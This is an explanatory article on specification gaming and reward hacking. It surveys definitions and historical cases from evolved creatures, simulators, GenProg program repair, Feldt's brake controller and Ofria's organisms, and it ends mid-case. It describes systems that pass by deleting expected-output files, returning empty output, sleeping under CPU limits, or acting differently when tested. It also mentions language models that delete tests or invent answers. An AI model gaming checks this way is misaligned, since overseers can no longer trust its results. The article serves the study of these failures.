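# Specification gaming examples first noticed as bugs in unrelated experiments

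## What is specification gaming, and why does it look like a bug?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, where engineers often build a system by defining a score and having a computer search for whatever scores best. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an overview from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of a robot arm. Its designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

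The intended outcome was the stack of two blocks. The objective, the quantity that training maximises, was the height of the bottom face. This height was also a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" to cover the objective as well as the training environment, any auxiliary rewards and anything else that conveys the task to the system. Proxies are common in this work. Rogero (2026) gives everyday examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automatic tests stands in for working code.

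### Two ways to search for a high score

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by repeatedly copying, varying and selecting candidates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from the field, explains the process with a legged robot. The program keeps a population of candidate controllers, copies them and makes small random changes to the copies. It then runs every candidate and scores it automatically with a fitness function, such as the distance the robot covers before it falls. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce to form the next generation, and the process repeats. No step refers to walking, so a controller that covers the same distance in some other way is just as likely to reproduce.

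Some evolutionary experiments have no explicit fitness function. Instead, digital organisms compete for processor time or memory, and the faster replicators take over. The experimenter can express what they want only through the rules of the environment, which can fail to capture it as easily as a score can.

Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is the expected return, the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

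G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The reward at each moment is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives and the only one it learns from.

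A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives the agent little to learn from, so designers often add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping can change which policy earns the most reward. Krakovna and colleagues attribute to shaping the case of a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled to hit bonus targets instead of finishing the race.

### The measured score and the intended value

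Write M(x) for the measured score of a candidate x, and V(x) for its value to the designer. Both loops push towards

x* = argmax M(x),

the candidate with the highest measured score among those the search reaches. V does not occur in the formula. Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry a cup of water across a room quickly, and scores it by the average speed of the cup on the way. The value is the share of the water that arrives. Here are four invented candidates:

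| Candidate | Behaviour | M: cup speed (m/s) | V: water delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Walks steadily with the cup upright | 0.8 | 95% |
| B | Runs and spills | 2.0 | 50% |
| C | Stands still | 0 | 0% |
| D | Throws the cup across the room | 9.0 | 0% |

The search makes no mistake in keeping D. If it had found only A and C, score and value would have agreed, and the designer would have had no reason to doubt the score. The problem begins once the search is good enough to find B or D. Krakovna and colleagues note that, in general, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting curve, in which proxy and true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

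Skalse and colleagues also formalized the idea, calling a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies, x and y, such that M(x) < M(y) while V(x) > V(y). A and B in the table meet this condition. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but these are worth 1 and 2 to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so leaving something out is sometimes harmless, though rarely in general. They prove that when the set of policies includes every one that chooses its actions partly at random, a pair of reward functions is not hackable only if one of them is constant.

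That standard is severe, as its inventors admit, because any possible bad swap counts, even one that no real search would make. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some baseline policy. If A is the baseline, B and D both fall short, but if B is the baseline, only D does. This definition is closer to what people mean when they complain of a bad result, but it needs an agreed baseline, which old experiments seldom have.

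### Wrong objective, broken code or good idea

When a search returns an odd result with a high score, the cause may be a flawed objective, a software bug, or just the observer's mistaken expectations, and at first these all look the same.

Lehman and colleagues report a clear case of a badly defined objective. An evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system that outperformed, by a factor of two, designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. The system met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The software had computed exactly what it was programmed to compute, and the researchers had not thought to specify a limit on thickness.

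A simulator exploit is a high-scoring behaviour that depends on an error in simulated physics or game code. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the designer's false assumptions about the physics were part of the specification, in reply to the possible objection that only the simulator was broken. A system that optimises real traffic might have the same problem if its designers assumed that the routing infrastructure had no security holes. Their argument is fair, though it stretches the word "specification" a long way.

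A bug is a departure from what the programmer meant, but a learning algorithm has no access to what the programmer meant, so it treats a bug like any other part of its environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which established "reward hacking" as a term in safety research, describes a hypothetical agent that finds a memory error in its own reward function. For the agent, "this is not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

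Some unexpected solutions are good. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with a move, now known as Move 37, that proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell such cases apart. The verdict also depends on the project's purpose, because the flipped block is a success for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can find high scores. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack often takes specific knowledge of the domain, even on tasks that a computer can check.

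### Gaming, tampering and the quarrel over "reward hacking"

Researchers have tried to give wrong objectives and broken code different names. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a misspecified reward function, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. In 2019 Victoria Krakovna described reward gaming as a design problem, in which the designer chose the wrong reward function. She described reward tampering as an implementation problem, in which the programmers implemented the function incorrectly or the agent can affect it because it sits inside the environment. By these definitions, the CoastRunners boat was gaming, while an agent that exploited a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert for millions of points was tampering. Krakovna added that nobody had a real example of an agent gaining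 control of the reward channel itself, which seemed different in kind.

The use of "tampering" has since narrowed to that kind of control. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues reserved the term for manipulation of the objective's physical form, such as a reward function stored on a computer, and listed simulator bugs as a separate class. Everitt and colleagues also exclude the gaming of a reward function. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detection methods, gives the example of a model that replaces a checking function with one that always returns a pass. Under this narrower definition, the Q\*bert agent did not tamper. Skalse and colleagues doubt that any definition sharply separates tampering from gaming a reward function. In principle, a reward function could penalise every form of tampering if its input captured the effects, and tampering would then be one more consequence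 of a badly written reward.

"Reward hacking" usually means specification gaming by a system trained or scored with a reward, but people disagree about whether the term fits a system that is only being scored. A language model that cheats on a test after its training is over receives no reward for the test. METR acknowledges this in a footnote but uses the term anyway, because it thinks the model learned to cheat during training and kept doing so afterward. In spring 2025, Byrnes objected in *steve2152's Shortform* (2019), a running thread of notes, that outsiders don't know whether the model learned this in training. In his view, a customer whose model edits the tests should not call it reward hacking. Rauno Arike replied that "reward hacking" could keep the training sense and "specification gaming" could cover any objective, including one written in a prompt. Byrnes countered that if the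 prompt asks the model to debug some code without cheating, and the model deletes the tests, it has violated the specification outright. Arike agreed that some such cases are plain failures to follow instructions.

Others have proposed new labels. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes "misspecified-reward exploitation", which happens over the course of training, from "task gaming", which is cheating on a task set in a prompt. Either can occur alone. A model may learn flattery because flattery is rewarded, without cheating on any task, and training on documents about reward hacking can make a model cheat even though no faulty reward ever reinforced the cheating. Turner, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, objects that the 2016 term also covers systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Turner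 thinks almost all the observed cases are specification gaming.

In November 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, settled on "reward hacking" for training and "cheating" for evaluations. NIST judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) requires only that the action is unintended by developers or users and scores highly on an evaluation function. That test applies equally well to an evolved robot and a chatbot. The dispute hardly matters for the older cases, because the function that scored the boat or the evolved creature was also the one that shaped it, as Byrnes accepts.

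### Why the first sign is a score that is too good

An ordinary software fault usually makes results worse, as when a program crashes or a robot falls over. An exploit does the opposite, since the search keeps it only because it outscores its rivals. The researcher is mostly watching M. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises engineers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. Where nobody has done that, the only visible symptom of a low V is an implausibly high M.

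Several of the stories in Lehman and colleagues begin with results that looked too good. Robert Feldt expected evolution to need many generations to produce software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck, but almost at once it produced solutions that were "suspiciously nearly perfect". He suspected a bug, as any programmer would, first in the search algorithm and then, when he found none there, in the physics simulator. In a program-repair experiment, many candidates with perfect scores appeared suddenly after several generations, but inspection by hand showed that the programs were still broken. Creatures bred for jumping seemed to improve nearly tenfold, but watching them showed that the improvement wasn't real.

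METR used the same clue deliberately, picking out runs with anomalously high scores and reading them by hand. When staff then read every run in the affected groups of tasks, they found far more cases, because many attempted exploits fail and leave an unremarkable score. The method doesn't work for tasks marked only pass or fail, since an honest pass and a dishonest one get the same mark. Cases noticed through their scores are therefore skewed towards exploits that succeeded and raised the score a lot.

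Most of the early cases turned up in experiments designed to answer another question. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying why neural networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Lehman and colleagues report that in both projects the evolved solutions exploited a regularity in the test set-up, and the researchers couldn't answer their question until they had repaired the set-up. Researchers in that position see an exploit as a fault in the apparatus.

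An experiment designed to study gaming can measure how often it happens. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave language models a batch of tasks in which one task file was empty, told them that a loose check would look for an answer to every task, and counted how often a model invented an answer without mentioning the empty file. The result is an exploit rate, the share of runs in which a system games its objective under a stated test procedure. An accidental discovery is usually reported as an anecdote, a single observed case without a denominator, which is the number of runs or experiments in which the behaviour could have occurred. Ofria had no reason to collect that number, since the organisms' trick was a problem to remove before the real experiment could start.

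## How did evolved creatures exploit simulated physics?

Simulated creatures have gained unearned speed or height either because the score counted an advantage they started with or because the simulator supplied energy by mistake. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, encountered both problems while trying to create animated animals that moved convincingly without anyone having to design each one. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the successful results, block-built animals that swim, walk, jump, follow a light and compete for a green cube.

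Each creature had a body of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small control network that read sensors in the body and applied torque at the joints. The body and network evolved together. A typical population had 300 creatures, the best fifth survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. A physics program computed gravity, friction, water resistance and collisions.

### Falling instead of walking

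Sims scored walking by a creature's average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motions. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first attempts instead produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to travel further. The physics here was correct, since a tall body starts with potential energy that falling turns into speed.

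A falling pole shows why taller creatures scored higher. If a uniform pole H metres tall tips over without its foot slipping, its centre of mass lands H/2 metres to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is H/20 metres per second. A 2-metre pole scores 0.1 and a 10-metre pole scores 0.5, without any muscles. Selection can favour height from the first generation because every small increase in height brings a small increase in score, whereas a walker has to move several joints in a workable order before it gets anywhere.

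Sims routinely inspected the most successful creatures of each run, and a falling tower is obvious on screen even if its score looks like progress. Some of the failures survive in a video that Sims labels "Virtual Creature Bloopers". To fix the problem, the program first ran each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then started to measure speed. A tower would fall during this period and begin its test lying down. Later runs produced creatures that shuffled, crawled like inchworms or hopped.

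The same trick could also work in the contests over the cube. Two creatures started on opposite sides of it, and each scored more for ending up closer to the cube than its opponent. A tall creature could just fall on it. Sims again let the bodies settle first, and also placed each one behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller bodies had to start further back. Some creatures that evolved under these rules still reached the cube by stretching out and falling forward onto it. The starting rule reduced the advantage of falling, but falling was hard to rule out entirely because it can be a reasonable way to reach something.

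### Krčah's jumpers and the second loophole

Peter Krčah, of Charles University in Prague, built on Sims's work with a different simulator. Krčah's thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), proposes Hierarchical NEAT, an algorithm for evolving bodies and control systems together, and reports that it significantly improved performance on every task tested. In such research, the score both guides the search and serves as evidence that one algorithm beats another, so an algorithm that was only better at finding loopholes could look better overall.

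In a task where creatures had to jump as high as possible, Krčah first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Lehman and colleagues report that this produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. They report that it also occasionally produced a tall, static tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start, but they do not say in how many runs this happened.

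Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start, so a tower that stood still scored nothing. The next experiments produced the nearly tenfold improvement that proved false when Krčah watched the creatures. They were extremely tall, with a few large blocks resembling a head on top of a long thin pole. At the start, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the somersault carried the foot, which was the block the new score tracked, high into the air.

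The table compares the two scores. The jumper's height and leap are from Krčah's experiment, and the other bodies are invented to match the descriptions.

| Body | First score: highest centre of gravity | Second score: highest position of the block that started lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, leaps 7 cm | about 15 cm | 7 cm |
| Static tower, 70 cm tall | 35 cm | 0 cm |
| Top-heavy pole, 70 cm tall, flips upside down | about 60 cm | about 70 cm |

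Krčah's second score stopped rewarding the motionless tower, but it still favoured tall creatures, because a pole that turns upside down lifts its foot by roughly its own length. This exploit was also harder to recognise, since a motionless tower obviously isn't jumping, while a somersaulting pole at least leaves the ground.

Sims had measured jumping slightly differently, by the height of the creature's lowest part at each moment. A static tower scores zero on this measure too, and a somersault earns less, because the foot stops counting once the head is below it. A tall body that swung its foot up quickly enough might still score something. Letting the body settle before the test would have toppled a top-heavy pole, but a tower with a broad base would have stayed up. Lehman and colleagues end their account of the jumpers with the somersault and describe no further fix.

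### Energy from rounding off time

Creatures in Sims's swimming experiment exploited errors in the simulated physics. Sims simulated water by turning off gravity and adding resistance to every moving surface, then scored creatures by their swimming speed. The published score gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that a creature could not win with one push at the start. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. The speed measure was sound, since the creatures did cover the simulated distance, but arithmetic errors were supplying the energy. Giving extra weight to late speed did not prevent this because the errors kept supplying energy.

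A simulator of this kind advances time in short steps. At the start of each step it calculates the forces, then moves everything as if those forces stayed constant until the next step. Sims's program at first used a simple Euler method, which Lehman and colleagues say worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when parts moved faster.

An oscillator shows how such errors can create energy. Consider a part of unit mass that swings back and forth on a spring with frequency w, in radians per second. Its position is x and its velocity is v. The explicit version of Euler's method computes both new values from the old ones:

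x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hw²x

The energy is E = ½(v² + w²x²). Substituting the new values into this formula makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

E′ = (1 + (wh)²)E.

In exact physics, E would stay constant. Here it grows at every step because the method moves in a straight line where the path should curve, so it always lands slightly outside the path.

With wh = 0.1, energy grows by 1% per step, or about 2.7-fold in 100 steps. With wh = 1, it doubles every step, reaching 1,024 times its original value after ten steps. If a step lasts a thirtieth of a second, the length of one frame in Sims's animations, then wh = 0.1 describes a part that swings about once every two seconds, and wh = 1 describes a part that swings nearly five times a second.

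Water resistance could hide the fault in ordinary swimming. If drag removes about a tenth of the part's energy in each step, the multiplier, averaged over a swing, becomes 1 + (wh)² − 0.1. For the slow part this is 0.91, so the motion dies down much as it should and nobody notices the 1% error. For the fast part it is 1.9. Between these speeds, once (wh)² exceeds 0.1, the error adds more energy than drag removes, and a search that rewards speed would tend to favor movements above that threshold.

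The calculation illustrates why fast twitching was an advantage, but it does not reproduce Sims's simulator, in which muscles drove many connected parts and the joints had limits.

Sims warned in print that evolving creatures would inevitably find such energy leaks, and he had changed the integration method by the time the work was published. The published simulator used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which evaluates the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and shortens the step when the error is too large. At wh = 1, Euler's method doubles the oscillator's energy, while the standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta formula, a close relative of the method Sims used, would multiply it by about 0.99. Lehman and colleagues say only that Sims patched the exploits, but he seems to have fixed this one by changing the method.

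### Faults at the point of contact

Collisions are hard to simulate because forces change abruptly. Two blocks that are apart at one step may overlap at the next, and the program then has to push them apart. If it pushes too hard, it adds energy to the simulation.

Lehman and colleagues report that in Sims's jumping experiment, an error in the collision code threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. A real animal can't do this, because two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cannot raise the body's centre of mass unless the animal also pushes against the ground. The creatures did rise, so a better measure of height would not have fixed the problem, and Sims had to correct the collision code.

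In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues at Cornell University and the University of Wyoming asked why evolved bodies had become no more complex in the nearly two decades since Sims. They suspected that rigid blocks were part of the reason, so they evolved soft robots made of small cubes. Some cubes swelled and shrank rhythmically by 20%, like muscle, and others were passive, either soft or stiff. A robot's basic score was how far its centre of mass had moved after ten muscle cycles. Each condition had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with 30 robots in each generation.

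That is a great deal of simulation, and the simulator saved computing time by taking the longest steps it judged safe. In the account that Lehman and colleagues give, it treated robots with many cells as less stable and simulated them in shorter steps. Robots evolved that had only a few cells, and these got a long step. The rest followed from the length of the step:

1. The bottom cells moved down far enough in one step to pass into the ground before the program had registered a collision.
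2. At the next step the program found the cells below the surface and applied an upward force to correct this.
3. The force threw the robot upwards with energy that its muscles had not supplied.
4. The robot came down and the cycle repeated, so that it vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground.

If the floor behaves like a spring, the depth to which a cell sinks into it matters a great deal. A spring of stiffness k, compressed by a depth d, holds energy ½kd². A cell that sinks in gradually slows down as it transfers this energy to the spring, but a cell that reaches depth d in a single time step has not slowed at all, so the spring can give it extra energy as it rebounds. At the same falling speed, a time step ten times longer allows the cell to sink ten times deeper and gain a hundred times as much extra energy.

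The simulator's developers knowingly made its floor soft. A very stiff floor would have forced the whole simulation to use very short time steps, so Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, gave the floor the same stiffness as whichever cell was touching it. This permitted "significant floor penetration in some cases", which they accepted because the behaviour still looked qualitatively right. They had also tested the program on a thin beam, where it predicted a bend of 0.822 millimetres against 0.823 from theory. These choices were sensible for a fast design tool, but a beam test covers the kind of motion its designer has in mind, and a search for speed favours creatures that exploit the simulator's largest errors when those errors make them faster.

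Hiller and Lipson's published rule for the time step does not include the number of cells, which complicates the story about cell numbers. The rule sets the step from the highest natural frequency of any bond between neighbouring cells, which depends on the bond's stiffness and the cells' mass. Under that rule, a robot would get longer steps by being soft all over, and shrinking would help only if it also removed the stiffest bonds. Cheney's team may have used a different version of the rule, or the later retelling may have simplified it. The energy probably did not come from the same source as in the oscillator example, because Hiller and Lipson's published equations update a cell's momentum first and then use the new momentum to move the cell. This order prevents steady energy growth as long as the step is short enough.

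To fix the bug, the team increased the damping when cells touched the ground, which absorbed some of the returned energy. They also raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce penetration. Cheney and colleagues do not mention the episode in their 2013 paper, and Lehman and colleagues do not record how anyone first noticed the bug. Bouncing alone would not have revealed it, because the 2013 paper presents a bouncing gait called the Jitter as one of several ordinary ways for a soft body to move. In this gait, a robot pushes itself forward by bouncing its rear section up and down.

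A little-known bug in Torque, a commercial game engine, caused a similar problem in NERO, a video game in which the player trains a team of simulated robots for combat. *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) describes how the player sets the score with sliders that reward or punish actions such as approaching an enemy or getting hit. The player can also put up walls that the robots must learn to get around. Lehman and colleagues report that during development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls and over the top. The score was again working as intended, since crossing a wall does bring a robot closer to the enemy. The wiggle was hard to miss because the player watches the robots evolve. The developers closed the loophole, and the robots went back to walking around the walls. In Stanley and colleagues'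 paper, the robots follow a wall until they find an opening, and some could find their way through mazes they had not trained on.

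## How did evolved programs get around their tests?

Evolved programs got around their tests mainly because many tests checked only for signs of failure, so a program that produced nothing to check could get a perfect score. In other experiments, the test data followed a pattern that programs could exploit more easily than they could learn the task. Sims's and Krčah's creatures could affect their scores only through their simulated bodies, but a program on an ordinary computer can also crash, pause or delete files.

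### Repairs that passed by doing less

GenProg uses an evolutionary algorithm to repair software. A user gives it a faulty program and a set of tests. Its fitness function counts the tests each candidate program passes, and the search ends when one passes them all.

The method often works. According to *Evolutionary Program Repair*, a project page by the research group squaresLab, GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each in a systematic study of programs totalling over 5 million lines of code. GenProg's inventors, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, now value it chiefly as proof that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. But a patch can only be as good as the tests used to select it. In a conference lecture, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), another of the inventors, compared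 automated repair to a child who gets into the bath but doesn't wash because nobody said to.

One of GenProg's first trials was on nullhttpd, a small web server that attackers could exploit through POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The researchers checked its repairs with five tests, such as fetching the home page. GenProg removed the server's ability to handle POST requests, which stopped the attack but also blocked legitimate POST requests. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

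MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only that each number in the output was no larger than the next. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because there were no numbers to compare. Given the input 3, 1, 2, the outputs "1, 2, 3", "7" and an empty list would each have passed. A complete test would also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Lehman and colleagues point out that people who write tests for human programmers rarely rule out an empty answer, because no human programmer would offer one as a repair. That assumption is unsafe for GenProg and for the coding models that game their tests today.

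In the program-repair experiment on assembly code, many broken programs suddenly got perfect scores. The test compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files, and gave higher scores for smaller differences. One candidate deleted those files when it ran. Weimer sums up the trick as deleting the trusted file and outputting nothing. Lehman and colleagues explain that with the files missing, the test function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

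Many perfect scores appearing at once were a better clue than a single one would have been. A real improvement normally starts in one candidate and spreads as that candidate reproduces. When many candidates reach the maximum together, the more likely explanation is a change in something they all share, which here was the test. The deletion also gave the candidate responsible no advantage, because selection cannot favour any candidate when all have the same score. The deletion may have arisen from random edits without selection ever favouring it.

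In another project, the researchers limited processor time to stop candidates that looped forever. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping uses almost no processor time, so these programs never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

GenProg also produced a patch for the programming language PHP that made it crash every time. The crash counted as a pass because PHP's own test software and the GenProg code around it used different rules to decode the number that Unix reports when a program ends. This number combines the exit code times 256 with the number of any signal that killed the program. Unix reports 256 for a program that fails with exit code 1, but may report 11 for one that it kills for an illegal memory access. Software that divides by 256 and drops the remainder gets 1 for the ordinary failure but 0 for the crash, and 0 is the code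 for success.

Weimer advises anyone writing tests for a repair system to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass them. For instance, a test that checks that a forbidden phrase is absent from the output will pass any program that prints nothing.

Some of GenProg's stranger candidate programs were probably just broken, since nothing suggests that their behavior raised a score. Weimer lists some that killed the shell that launched them, some that used up memory until Linux started killing processes, sometimes including GenProg itself, and some that sent so much email that Amazon's cloud service suspected spam.

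### Feldt's aircraft brake and the number that escaped every limit

Engineers sometimes run several versions of a program and take a majority vote, which helps only if the versions fail on different inputs. Hiring several teams to write the versions is expensive, and the teams may make the same mistakes. Robert Feldt, of Chalmers University of Technology, tried to evolve the versions instead (*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, 1998).

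The programs controlled a brake for aircraft landing on a runway, though Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooked a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program set the brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable. The brake had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. The force on the cable could not exceed 360 kilonewtons, the pilot could not experience more than 2.8 g, and the force on the hook had to stay within the airframe's limit. A simulator added a penalty for each violation, so a perfect program would score zero.

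Feldt was right to find it implausible that an earlier attempt had produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, because the problem was hard. In the published experiment, Feldt evolved 80 programs, each the best of a run with 1,000 candidates and 200 generations, and tested them on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The best program failed in 392 cases and the average program in about 1,299.

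Lehman and colleagues attribute those scores to overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. An eight-bit unsigned integer, for example, can hold only the values from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 brings it back to 0, much as a car's odometer rolls over. Suppose a simulator stores force in such an integer, calculates it as 16 times the brake setting, and penalises anything above 200:

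| Brake setting | True force | Stored force | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 160 | No |
| 15 | 240 | 240 | Yes |
| 16 | 256 | 0 | No |
| 17 | 272 | 16 | No |

A search that raised the setting one step at a time would be penalized at 13 and might return to lower settings. Feldt's programs were formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and one extra multiplication can produce an enormous number in a single step. This may explain why the exploit appeared so early.

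According to Lehman and colleagues, the force at the moment when the hook caught the cable sometimes rolled over to zero, which meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, instead says that the programs output "NotANumber" at a crucial step. NotANumber, or NaN, is a special value that a computer stores when a calculation, such as infinity minus infinity, has no meaningful answer.

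The 2002 account fits the published set-up better. The simulator ran in Java, and the programs could use floating-point numbers, which do not roll over in that language. A number that is too large becomes infinity, and further arithmetic can turn infinity into NaN ("not a number"). Any test of whether NaN is greater than a limit comes out false. If the simulator's rule was "if the force is greater than 360, add a penalty", NaN would not trigger the penalty, and it could get past the limits on distance and deceleration in the same way. Zero force would satisfy the limits on stress, but the aircraft would run past the end, which carried a heavy penalty in the published score. An aircraft with the maximum permitted energy, 88.1 million joules, needs an average retarding force of about 263 kilonewtons to stop in 335 metres. Rolling over to zero is still possible if some part of the simulator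 used integers, or if only the recorded force was wrong and the brake still worked.

Feldt fixed the fault, reviewed the simulator for similar ones and restarted the experiment. Feldt's 1998 paper does not mention the episode, but it warns that the software evaluating the programs must be free of errors because it is "a single point of failure" for all of them.

*Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) then proposed another use for evolved programs, which was to learn early in a project which requirements were difficult. As evidence, it reported that 400 evolved brake controllers had trouble with light, fast aircraft and with the aircraft that carried the most energy. Some did better on one of these only by doing worse on the other. None broke the limit on cable force, so a cheaper cable might have been enough. An engineer could take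 findings like these to the customer before anyone wrote the real software, provided that the same things are difficult for evolved programs and for human programmers. Feldt left open whether they are.

The 2002 thesis built directly on the overflow surprise by using search to find faults deliberately. Feldt's prototype, WiseR, assembled small pieces of test code into new tests and looked for ones that showed a program behaving in ways its developer had not yet seen. The developer then decided whether the behaviour was correct. In a case study, WiseR found tests that revealed flaws in both a program and its specification, though Feldt had tried it only on small problems.

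Lehman and colleagues report that later researchers considered this work important to the early growth of search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to tasks such as testing. The idea predates the overflow. Feldt reviews several earlier systems that used genetic algorithms to generate tests, including one that found inputs causing errors in a real safety-critical program.

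### Patterns in the test data

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune's study of forgetting had a loophole in the order in which it presented objects. The only detailed account of it, like those of the next two cases, comes from Lehman and colleagues. The simulation presented objects to each agent several times, rewarding it for eating food and punishing it for eating poison. The researchers changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that agents had to learn this during their lives instead of inheriting it. But they always alternated food and poison.

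Because food alternated with other objects, a network could succeed without seeing them. It only had to take the opposite of its most recent reward as its next choice, so that it ate one object and refused the next. Over 100 objects, this rule would get nearly every choice right, but it would get only about 50 right if the order were random and half the objects were food. The researchers became suspicious when they found that high-scoring networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensor input. They solved the problem by randomising the order.

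Charles Ofria's organisms were small programs that copied themselves. By performing certain tasks, they could run faster and so copy themselves faster. To keep these speedups out of his study of high mutation rates, Ofria made the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This should have stopped copying rates from rising in the main population.

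Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed a test that removed only fast copiers. Two stages of evolution could explain the delay. A mutation that stopped copying only in the test would not have harmed an organism in the main population, and the test would then have missed any later mutation that made its descendants copy faster.

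Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the inputs in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

A simple model shows why this worked. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p, independently in the test and afterwards. It passes the test with probability 1 − p and later gains the extra speed with probability p, so the chance of both is

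p(1 − p).

An organism that always performs the task has p = 1 and never gets through. An organism with p = ½ has the best chance, succeeding a quarter of the time. Testing each mutant k times would change the formula to p(1 − p)ᵏ. With three tests, the best value of p is ¼ and the chance of success falls to about 0.11, but no fixed number of tests reduces it to zero.

The fix that finally worked was to track copying rates along each line of descent and, as the experiment ran, delete any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain by behaving differently in a test, because the system now measured its copying speed in the experiment itself.

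### A winning move far off the board

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry used an evolved neural network that took in the board and output the coordinates of its next move. Its output units used an exponential function to cover a wide range of coordinates, so a modest input could produce a huge number, such as about 1.2 million from an input of 14.

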